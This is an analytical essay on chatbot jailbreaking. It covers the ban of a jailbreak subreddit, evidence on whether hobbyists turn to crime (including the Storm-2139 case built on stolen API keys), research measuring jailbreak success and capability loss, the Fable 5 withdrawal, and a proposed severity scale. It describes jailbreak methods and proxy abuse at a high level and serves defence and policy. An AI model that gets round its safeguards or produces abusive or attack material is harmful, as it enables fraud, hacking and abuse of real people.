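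Developers could also try to reduce demand for jailbreaks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that people jailbreak ChatGPT because the company hasn't yet worked out how to give them enough control, and that the need will shrink as it does. The DAN writers who spoke to Getahun mostly agreed that some filters should exist but thought OpenAI's were too strict, so looser rules might have satisfied them as users, though they would do less for people who enjoy trying to beat the filters.

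### When a forum closes

Jailbreak Chat's maintenance ended in 2024. The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew much larger and had more than 229,000 members when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, about eighteen times as many as after its first six months. Even allowing for inactive members, people clearly kept joining despite years of patching.

In its notice, Reddit cited Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of the site, but didn't say how the forum had broken it. PiunikaWeb, a small technology news outlet, reported the ban that day and relayed an X user's complaint that the community had received no warning. Some people guessed that the prompts might have affected Reddit's deals to supply data to AI companies. X was also about to forbid users to jailbreak AI systems, under new terms of service that would take effect on 15 January 2026. PiunikaWeb added that the code-sharing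 site GitHub was removing repositories, and saw signs of coordination among the big platforms, though similar action by three companies is weak evidence that they planned it together.

Two days after the ban, someone registered a web address for a successor with the same name. It runs on Lemmy, free software for setting up Reddit-style forums, so its operators make their own rules and Reddit can't close it. URLert, an automated service that scans websites, describes it as a place to share jailbreaks for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The scan ranks it about 1.83 millionth among websites in popularity, which suggests that most of the 229,000 members didn't move there. They may have gone to Discord instead. PiunikaWeb reported that servers there were filling up with former members, and large ones such as Pliny's already existed.

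Nobody appears to have measured whether the ban reduced jailbreaking or only dispersed it. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* asserts that jailbreaking "simply moved elsewhere", but it is an opinion piece and gives no figures. The claim could well be true only of the most committed members.

*The Big Ban Theory* (2026) is a dataset of moderation decisions on Reddit, including several bans after which many members rebuilt their communities on Voat, a similar site. Many kept their usernames, so researchers can compare what the same people posted before and after. The matched records leave out anyone who changed usernames or quit, and a successful ban would make people quit. A study of r/ChatGPTJailbreak would therefore need to measure total activity as well as follow individuals. It would also need access to Discord servers and a comparison with jailbreak forums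 that stayed open, because a new model launch can increase activity on all of them at once.

Until somebody does this, the pattern of posting in 2023 is the best clue. A few regulars who spend months refining prompts can move to a new server in an afternoon. People who post once or only read are less likely to follow, and because occasional posters supplied so many of the prompts, losing them could slow the supply of new prompts. Malicious actors may behave more like the regulars. A fraudster who expects to make money from a jailbreak has more reason to find the new server than a bored student does, so a ban could remove most of a forum's readers but few of the dangerous ones.

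## Do hobbyists themselves go on to commit crimes?

People worried that technical hobbies could lead to crime long before anyone was jailbreaking chatbots. The National Crime Agency looked for evidence of this among young British hackers in *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), using interviews with offenders, police intelligence and academic studies. Some of the offenders had started on game-cheating websites or forums for "modding" (altering) games, then moved on to criminal hacking forums. Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?* reports that money wasn't necessarily a priority for them, and that they mainly wanted to complete a challenge and impress their peers. One, who went to prison for hacking and fraud, told officers that "it made me popular, I enjoyed the feeling". Out-Law's *Availability of hacking tools encouraging cyber crime, says NCA report* reports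 that 61% of hackers began before they were 16, and that the average age of suspects in the agency's 2015 cybercrime investigations was 17.

The agency's interviews are limited evidence that jailbreakers will take the same path, although some writers of DAN prompts also wanted recognition. The agency acknowledged that it relied on a fairly small number of interviews. According to the BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*, police had already arrested or cautioned the people interviewed.

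### Why interviews with offenders overstate the link

Suppose that 1,000 young people commit computer crimes and that 600 of them used to visit game-cheat forums. The forums look like a training ground. But if a million young people visited those forums, the 600 are only 0.06% of them, and the other 99.94% never offended. In general:

share of hobbyists who offend = share of offenders who were hobbyists × number of offenders ÷ number of hobbyists

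Interviews with offenders can only supply the first number on the right, the share of offenders who had the hobby. That share can be high just because the hobby is popular. In 2019, 72% of British 12- to 15-year-olds played games online. If 72% of offenders of that age had played too, knowing that someone played would not help predict whether they would offend. Likewise, if one UK adult in eleven has tried to get past a chatbot's refusal, we should expect about one fraudster in eleven to have done it even if jailbreaking has no connection with fraud.

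Offenders' memories may add to the problem. An offender who tells police how they started will probably mention the forum where they learned to hack, but no one will ask the thousands of people who read the same forum and lost interest.

The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) comes closer to measuring a rate. It examined 67 young people involved in DDoS attacks, which knock somebody offline by flooding their connection with traffic. Eight of them (12%) went on to more serious computer crimes, though because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. All 67 had already broken the law, so the figure measures how often minor offenders become serious ones. The rate for people who only play games must be far lower, and the agency stresses that the vast majority of gamers never progress to cybercrime.

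The agency also examined 188 people referred to its prevention programme between 2017 and 2020, and knew of only nine who had offended again. It takes this as a sign that the programme works. That may well be true, but there was no comparison group, and some of these teenagers would have stopped offending anyway. The count also leaves out anyone who reoffended without being caught. Still, both samples suggest that most young people who commit minor computer offences stop, usually, according to the agency, after contact with the police or after leaving the groups that encouraged them.

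### How the path in gaming differs from jailbreaking

In the agency's account, a typical path begins when a DDoS attack hits a player during a game. The player looks up how it happened, often finds a video explaining it, and pays for a service that carries out such attacks, then uses it on an opponent for revenge or to win. Some players don't know that this is a crime. A few become interested in the technology, meet more experienced people and try something harder, such as breaking into their school's network.

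A first chatbot jailbreak usually breaks a company's terms of service and produces some text. It doesn't usually involve an opponent, whereas the first offence in the gaming story already has a victim. A jailbreaker therefore has to take a larger step to become a criminal, and needs some incentive to take it.

The people hobbyists meet online could lead them into crime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied an archive of more than 100 million posts and messages from criminal forums and chat channels. They argue that people have exaggerated the role of jailbroken models in teaching newcomers to hack, because newcomers value the company and sense of belonging as much as the knowledge. If that is right, the other people on a server matter more than what a jailbreak teaches a teenager. The National Crime Agency noticed that gaming and hacking sections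 are often on the same website, so a player who came for the games can easily end up in the hacking section. A jailbreak forum whose members also trade stolen accounts would carry a similar risk.

### Stolen access and the Storm-2139 case

Another reason hobbyists might commit crimes is that the best models are expensive to use heavily, and developers ban accounts that break their rules. Someone who wants long, unrestricted role-play, for example, would find it convenient to use another person's account.

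Companies that build on a hosted model identify themselves with an API key, which works like a password. Anyone who has the key can use the model at the company's expense. People who share stolen keys often do it through a reverse proxy, a server that adds the key to other users' requests and passes them on, so those users never need to see it. One regular user of these proxies wrote in 2024 that people had been discussing them openly on 4chan for at least a year.

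In late July 2024 Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' keys to make forbidden images with DALL-E, the OpenAI image generator that Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud service. That December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images.

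In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants and accused them of developing or supplying the tools. They went by Fiz, Drago, cg-dot and Asakuri, and appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) also describes seven users and a person in Austria linked to one of the group's websites. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid interfering with a possible criminal case.

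Microsoft alleges that the group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It doesn't know exactly how the group got all the keys, but believes some came from public sources. Programmers sometimes publish a key by accident when they share their code. The group's software let users request pictures through a simple form, without writing any code.

Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Its slides about the case list women, minority groups, celebrities and children as targets of abusive images. The scale of the theft is less certain. One person emailed Microsoft's lawyers about a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a scheme that might have taken millions of dollars' worth of service. But several people who wrote to the lawyers were suspected members of the group trying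 to blame one another, so the figures need independent confirmation.

All of this comes from Microsoft, which brought the case, and the defendants may dispute it. After the court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, members posted the names, personal details and in some cases photographs of Microsoft's lawyers on the channels where they discussed the case. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline that runs to June 2026, records the seizure but no judgment or arrest. It mentions prison sentences in the case of a phishing service called Fake ONNX, so Microsoft would probably have added any conviction in this case. It is unclear whether the civil claims have been settled or are still open.

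### Were the defendants hobbyists?

Microsoft's allegations don't describe the defendants as role-play hobbyists, though people often associate stolen keys with such hobbyists. The allegations cover what the defendants did in 2024 and include little about what they did before. Microsoft also found that at least one defendant had been active on a site where people trade data from security breaches. If that activity came first, this person doesn't count as a hobbyist who turned to crime.

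Microsoft accuses four of the seven users of making abusive images. The other three, who appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. They may have just wanted to use an expensive model without paying. If so, they are the most plausible example in the case of hobbyists turning to crime, because the offence was the stolen access, which they could have used to make harmless pictures.

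Their guilt depends partly on what they knew. Microsoft alleges that all seven knowingly used the group's tools to gain unlawful access. But a person who joins a free proxy through a forum link might not ask who is paying for it, just as some young gamers don't realise that paying for a DDoS attack is illegal. A hobbyist can therefore commit a crime without setting out to. For most people, this seems a more likely route into crime than a sudden interest in fraud, and a developer could probably reduce it by making legitimate access cheaper.

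The harm these users cause also varies greatly, from costing a company money by stealing a few hours of computing time to injuring a real person by making a sexual image of them. Counting both as "hobbyists who turned to crime" in one statistic would hide that difference.

### Teenagers arrested in Japan

In February 2025, Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* (2025) reported that Japanese police had arrested three students aged 14 to 16 whom they suspected of computer crimes. The students had allegedly used ChatGPT to help fraudulently obtain more than 1,000 mobile phone lines, which they then resold. The resale suggests that money was at least part of the motive.

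In December 2025, Tokyo police served a warrant on a 17-year-old from Osaka over a cyberattack on the company that runs Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reported that he had allegedly used a program made with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million sets of membership details. Police had not confirmed any misuse of the data. Digital Watch's *Japanese high-schooler suspected of hacking net-cafe chain using AI* adds that the program sent the company's servers about 7.24 million unauthorised commands. NJIT's *2026*, a less direct account in an article on AI-assisted attacks, says his motive was to buy Pokémon cards.

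That motive is financial, even if it sounds childish. Police had also arrested him in November in a separate credit-card fraud case, so he can't be treated simply as a curious boy who got carried away with a chatbot, though the arrest dates don't establish which alleged offence came first.

In another case, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026), a 15-year-old student in Saitama used ChatGPT to help write a program that attacked Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. The attack cancelled about 46,000 customers' accounts and forced the service to suspend operations temporarily. The OECD's summary is AI-generated and doesn't mention a motive.

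The chatbot probably saved these teenagers some programming, though it is hard to know how much. These accounts don't connect any of them with a jailbreak community, but short news stories rarely cover a suspect's online friendships, so a connection could have gone unreported. The teenagers also may not have needed a jailbreak. A program that sends millions of requests to a server can look like ordinary software, and a chatbot might write most of it without detecting its purpose. In that case, they misused the chatbot without help from a jailbreak community.

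An earlier Japanese arrest shows the risk of reading too much into a suspect's inexperience. Friday Digital's *A 25-year-old IT amateur man “abused ‘wild generation AI'* describes a man with no background in computing whom police arrested in May 2024 for making ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) with generative AI. He was apparently not new to crime, since police found the software after arresting him on suspicion of using forged identification to get a SIM card.

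### A study that would give a rate

The National Crime Agency's interviews show that some people move from a technical hobby into crime, and the Storm-2139 users probably include a few who did so with AI. Neither shows what share of jailbreakers go on to commit crimes, and nobody appears to have followed members of a jailbreak forum over time to find out.

Such a study would enrol people as they joined several forums, including those who only read, and track whether they later committed crimes. Researchers would exclude anyone with an earlier offence or a history on criminal forums. They would compare the rest with people of the same age, from the same countries, who belonged to ordinary programming or modding forums. The National Crime Agency lists an interest in technology and an appetite for risk among the likely signs that someone may get involved in cybercrime. Both traits could also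 attract people to jailbreaking, so jailbreakers might offend more often than the average person even if the forum had no effect on them.

The groups would have to be large because crime is rare. Suppose 2 in 1,000 people in the comparison group commit a computer crime within five years, and belonging to a jailbreak forum doubles that rate. Researchers would need about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues found posting jailbreaks would be far too few, since only about three of them would offend even at the doubled rate. The 229,000 members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak would have been plenty if enough of them had agreed to take part.

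Asking people for consent to check their police records would bias the results, because someone planning a fraud is unlikely to agree. Researchers could instead match usernames from jailbreak forums to accounts on criminal ones. *Can We Unmask the Underground?* (Hassane Amadou, Fouad and Motii, 2026) used CrimeBB, an archive of about 110 million posts by 6 million members of 36 underground forums. But matching would miss anyone who changed their name, as it does in studies of banned subreddits, and people who talk about crime on a forum may not have committed any.

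The same archive, which covers more than 700,000 members of the hacking forum HackForums from 2007 to 2024, could support a quicker study. Researchers could count how many of the members who first posted in a hobby section later offered stolen data or illegal services. The result would probably overestimate the rate among jailbreakers, since these members had already chosen to join a hacking forum. But it would include people who posted for a few months and then left, whom police interviews can't reach.

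## When does a public jailbreak give someone real power to do harm?

A jailbreak makes someone more dangerous only if the model's answer is correct, detailed enough to act on and hard to get elsewhere. A screenshot on a forum usually shows only that the model didn't refuse. A chatbot that agrees to explain how to break into a company's network might give only obvious advice, such as guessing the password. Many researchers used to make much the same mistake as forum users by counting any answer without a refusal as a success.

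### Answers that only look dangerous

One published study claimed that translating forbidden questions into a little-used language jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. The study's example answer broke off partway through what appeared to be bomb-making instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and read GPT-4's answers to the end. Most were empty or incoherent, and the bomb instructions contained nothing anyone could use.

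They then wrote and collected 313 forbidden questions on subjects such as violence, fraud and illegal goods, and had a language model mark the answers:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't. The marks for how specific and how convincing the answer is run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but is vague (0.25) and half convincing (0.5) scores the average of those two marks, 0.375. To check the marking, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 answers. The usual method, which searches an answer for phrases of refusal, scored jailbreaks an average of 0.48 higher than the human ratings, compared with 0.01 higher for the new method.

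Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks, and only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. But someone who tried all of them and kept the best answer to each question would have averaged 0.95. They would have to recognise the best answer, which is easy for an expert but hard for a beginner, who needs the help more.

The researchers also chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This made the test safe to publish, but even a model with a perfect score would save an attacker only about an hour of searching.

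Two years later, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found the same problem with translation. They put 50 harmful requests to three small open-weight models. Translation succeeded in 144 of 150 cases by the refusal-phrase method, but in only four when another model judged the answers by StrongREJECT's criteria. Nobody checked this judge against human ratings, so the count of four may be slightly off. But the researchers also reviewed 50 answers from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which is no use to an attacker.

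The same study has a less comforting result. The researchers asked an old model, Llama 2, each question 100 times without any jailbreak, and for half the questions at least one answer passed the stricter test. Small chances add up quickly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is:

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60%

Someone with a downloaded model can keep asking all night, with no account for a developer to flag.

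### Does jailbreaking make a model less capable?

A bad answer may mean that the model still partly refused, or that the jailbreak made it less capable. To distinguish between the two, Souly and colleagues tested jailbreaks in cases where the model was unlikely to refuse anyway. They gave the jailbroken questions to Dolphin, a model that its makers had retrained not to refuse, and used the same jailbreaks on harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

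Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely. It takes an expert to judge whether a weapon design would work, so the researchers used questions in mathematics and biology with known answers. They made models refuse these harmless subjects, jailbroke them, and marked the results. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

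jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Accuracy under a jailbreak is measured only on the questions that the model didn't refuse. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of a set of school mathematics problems right. The most damaging of the eight jailbreaks cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and a jailbreak's success at overcoming refusals didn't predict how much it reduced accuracy.

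The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals by rewording sums to sound criminal, such as adding one bomb to another. They kept only the problems that the model could solve when unicorns replaced the bombs, so that odd wording wouldn't explain a wrong answer. Two jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. In one problem about smugglers' pay, a jailbroken model showed detailed working but got a difference of 7 kilograms instead of 20, and a reader who couldn't do the sum would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

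Newer results suggest that jailbreaks reduce the performance of more capable models less, which is worse for defenders than the earlier finding by Nikolić and colleagues that larger models lost as much as smaller ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking real products. The researchers tried ten ways of phrasing each task and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the more capable Opus 4.6, with its reasoning effort at maximum, lost 7.7%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets.

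The two studies used different jailbreaks, which may explain part of their disagreement. In the 2025 study, the jailbreaks that reduced performance most had a second model rewrite the question. If the rewriting loses a detail, the model answering the question can't recover it, however capable it is. The 2026 study used fixed templates, many of which disguised the question without changing it, and a stronger model is better at working out the original question.

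Role-play, which is common on jailbreak forums, and other methods that left the question undisguised generally lowered the scores of models more capable than Haiku 4.5 by less than 10%. A forum prompt that works on a strong model can therefore give its user nearly all of the model's knowledge. But most of the 28 jailbreaks couldn't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Among those that could, the best combination of evasion and preserved performance came from an automated attack, which evaded the biology classifiers 92% to 100% of the time and lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. Unlike a joke that someone pastes into a chatbot, this attack uses text that a program finds by trial and error.

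Answering exam questions is also easier than carrying out a long task. In a preliminary test in which Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, a selection of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Small errors matter more when every step depends on the last. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 72% of its attacks, but if a jailbreak lowers that rate to 97%, it will complete only 38%. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to count on jailbroken models being less capable. Their warning is fairly credible because their company would benefit if jailbreaks did make models less capable.

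### Three weeks without Fable 5

A correct and detailed answer may still be available elsewhere, which was the main point in dispute when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software flaws. It released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 because it believed new safeguards would keep this ability from people who would misuse it. A way around those safeguards would therefore have been worrying even if the first output obtained that way was harmless.

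Pliny the Liberator claimed to have found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that he also claimed to have leaked the model's system prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that his examples didn't show a real jailbreak. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, treats the model's restrictions as broken.

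Part of this disagreement seems to be about the word "jailbreak", which people usually apply even when the resulting answer is unremarkable. Anthropic was more concerned with whether anyone had gained access to the model's dangerous abilities. A leaked system prompt matters little on either view, since Anthropic publishes its own system prompts.

The government acted on a different report. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". By CNAS's account, the administration intervened when Anthropic did not immediately fix the weakness and disable access.

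On 12 June, Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. CNAS says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

There was a reasonable case for acting before anyone knew the technique's full scope. Amazon's demonstration showed only some of what the technique could do, and the underlying model's own developer had hesitated to release it. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, testers at the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken single exchanges within hours and longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. These statements can both be true if the institute's jailbreak worked only for some kinds of request,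 but an official reading them in June could reasonably have been worried.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, argued that the order was disproportionate. The company said the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It said that, from what it had seen, the technique had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It warned that withdrawing products over narrow jailbreaks would, if applied as a general rule, stop nearly all releases of new frontier models, because every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses.

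Anthropic then tested its claim about other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce Fable 5's code for demonstrating an attack on one flaw. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

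These tests are good evidence that Amazon's findings gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that reveals easy flaws might also reveal hard ones. The best check would be to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique didn't expose any ability unique to that model, but the company hasn't described such a test.

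The attack code is also harder to dismiss than the flaws. Anthropic's list of uses, published after the relaunch, puts writing attack code in a higher-risk group that Fable 5 is supposed to block, even though Anthropic called everything in the report routine defensive work from the safety margin. By that list, the safeguards failed, although the failure was harmless if Haiku 4.5 would write the same code for anyone who asked.

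### A scale for severity

The argument over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because companies and officials had no common way to rate jailbreaks. When the model returned, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting new jailbreaks and proposed a rating system, which it is developing with partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, followed. Its levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

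A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** what the jailbreak adds to other available tools. The top score, 4, is for expert-level work, or a large speed-up for experts, that could do severe damage. The score is lower if an expert has to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
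- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. A capability gain of zero ends the process, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however famous it is. Reviewers can raise a provisional level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

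In one hypothetical case, a prompt with a million views gets a chatbot to find the long-known Log4Shell flaw. In another, a specialist spends months on a technique that makes a model write working attacks on unknown flaws in many kinds of software, then reports it only to the developer.

| | Viral prompt | Specialist's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not needed | High |
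| Ease of weaponization | Not needed | Low, if each attack takes skilled prompting |
| Discoverability | Not needed | 0, while it stays confidential |
| Result | CJS-0 | Probably near the middle of the scale, and higher if reviewers use their discretion |

If the specialist in the second case posted the method, its discoverability would immediately rise from zero to the maximum score. Ease of weaponization might rise within weeks, because forum users are good at turning an awkward technique into a prompt that anybody can paste. The capability gain would stay the same, because publication doesn't change what the model can do. Sharing a jailbreak can therefore make it much more dangerous only if it already gave access to a serious capability.

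Adding the scores can rank a public, easy and broad jailbreak with a tiny capability gain above a secret one that exposes a single devastating flaw. Anthropic's draft deals with this problem by letting reviewers raise the level if a particular output is severe enough. That is sensible, but the hardest cases still depend on judgment, and developers may be the ones judging their own products.

The scale also gives less weight to a jailbreak that lets a novice do what experts already do easily than to one that helps the experts. This suits a developer worried about the most advanced attacks. But there are far more novices than experts, and raising thousands of them to ordinary competence could do a lot of damage even if no single attack looked impressive.

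The scale doesn't cover ordinary fraud, because it rates only cyber jailbreaks, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover scams that involve no hacking. A prompt that gets a model to write convincing scam letters to lonely pensioners might deserve a high rating for harm, but on a different scale.

CNAS proposes four criteria. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many subjects the jailbreak covers, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can get or reproduce it. The fourth, "depth", is whether it works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out alone. This is a useful addition because jailbroken models seem to lose a lot of ability in agent tasks. A forum screenshot normally proves only that the jailbreak worked for one exchange.

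### Why the stakes rise with each model

Even a perfect jailbreak only stops a model from refusing, so how much it helps an attacker depends on how capable the model is. In 2026, models became much better at hacking. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, poorly defended company network. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built the simulation, reported that Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. On average, it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

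By December the AI Security Institute had a much harder test called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

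The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results show roughly how much a complete bypass would help an attacker but don't measure how hard it would be to get one. The simulated network also had no security staff trying to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even a real bypass would have to keep working for hours, on an account that the developer may be monitoring, without making the model much less capable.

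These models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the first Astra model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with Sol's 17%, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". However, OpenAI says that in tests led by its own experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack.

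Astra's better safeguards partly make up for its greater ability. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, it let through about a fifth as many requests as GPT-5.6 Sol. But on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards off never got through the network, while Astra always did. For that kind of attack, a rare bypass of Astra could help an attacker more than any number of bypasses of GPT-5.6 Sol.

How much an attacker gains from a jailbreak also depends on which models they can download. In tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, and the AI Security Institute has since found a smaller gap. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's estimate that the length of cyber task the best models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, an attacker who jailbroke the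 newest closed model instead of using an open one could complete tasks roughly 2.4 times as long if the closed model were six months ahead, and 4.4 times as long if it were ten months ahead.

That advantage fades as open-weight models catch up, so a jailbreak of a new model is most valuable in the months just after release, when hobbyists are also most eager to find and post one. The gap could widen again, though. The institute measured it before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a jump in ability, and it cautions that open-weight models may not catch up as quickly this time.

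## Do criminal forums take up public jailbreaks?

Members of criminal forums seek, swap and sell jailbreaks. It is harder to establish whether the jailbreaks help them much, and how many came from hobbyists. The most thorough research on how useful forum members find AI is by Hughes and colleagues at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, who conclude that it has changed little for most members. Security companies that investigate the products sold on the same forums usually sound more worried.

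### What forum members say about AI

The researchers searched CrimeBB, the archive of underground forums, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept all 97,895 matching threads (an opening post and its replies) that began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Many of them have little to do with AI, because a single use of a word like "model" was enough to include a thread.

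The team first used a topic model, software that groups texts by how similar their language is. From the 122 topics it produced, the researchers picked out 11 about AI, including one about jailbreaks and WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. None of the 11 ever had more than 100 new threads in a month. The real numbers were probably higher, because the software assigned no topic to 44% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI.

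The team then read 3,203 threads closely. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 to cover the range of topics. They found the other 2,603 by using an open-weight model to pick out threads that seemed to be about "vibe coding", telling an AI in ordinary language what a program should do and letting it write the code. These threads were longer and more detailed than the rest, but the researchers say that relying on them alone would have given a wholly misleading picture, because other uses of AI were far more common in the random sample. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

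Forum members were strongly interested in jailbreaks. They asked for free access to chatbots that claimed to have no restrictions, speculated about the future of hacking, and posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed crime, though most of its answers were very general. When one user posted a tutorial on disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that if criminals really worked like this, a security analyst could finish the day's work in an hour. The researchers found no significant evidence that novices were successfully using these chatbots to learn hacking or write working malware, and no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw.

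Most of the members who praised AI could already program, and they used it mainly for routine tasks in their day jobs or hobbies. Novices had less use for AI because people on these forums sell ready-made criminal software, or give it away once it becomes less effective. A newcomer who can copy a working program gains no new capability from a jailbroken chatbot that writes a worse one.

Spammers and small-time fraudsters benefited most from chatbots. They used them to fill web pages that earn advertising money, write e-books, run social media bots and keep up conversations in romance scams. Some of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of copying, pasting and editing. AI also hurt some of these people. Google's AI summaries reduced visits to spam sites, and romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead. Much of this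 work doesn't require a jailbreak, since any chatbot will write an e-book about affiliate marketing.

Forum members might have had successes that the researchers missed. Even if none of 300 random threads described one, about 1% of all the threads, or nearly a thousand, still could. But the 20,000 extra discussions make it unlikely that the researchers missed that many. A smaller study of 160 threads by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, which Hughes and colleagues cite, also found a lot of interest in jailbreaking mainstream products, but little successful use of custom-made criminal ones.

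### What a short-lived jailbreak costs a criminal

Forum members had some early successes with jailbreaks, but from late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some recommended DeepSeek, a Chinese model that they found less restricted. Others turned to jailbreaks for open-weight models, which they ran on their own computers. Those jailbreaks keep working, but the models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse answers.

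Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards raise the cost of crime even when people can get around them. Spam and small fraud earn very little per victim, so they are profitable only when run on a large scale with little effort. A fraudster who has to look for a new jailbreak every few days can't leave an automated system running unattended. The researchers compare safeguards to police action against services that rent out DDoS attacks. New services keep appearing, but the disruption makes the business more expensive and stops it from growing.

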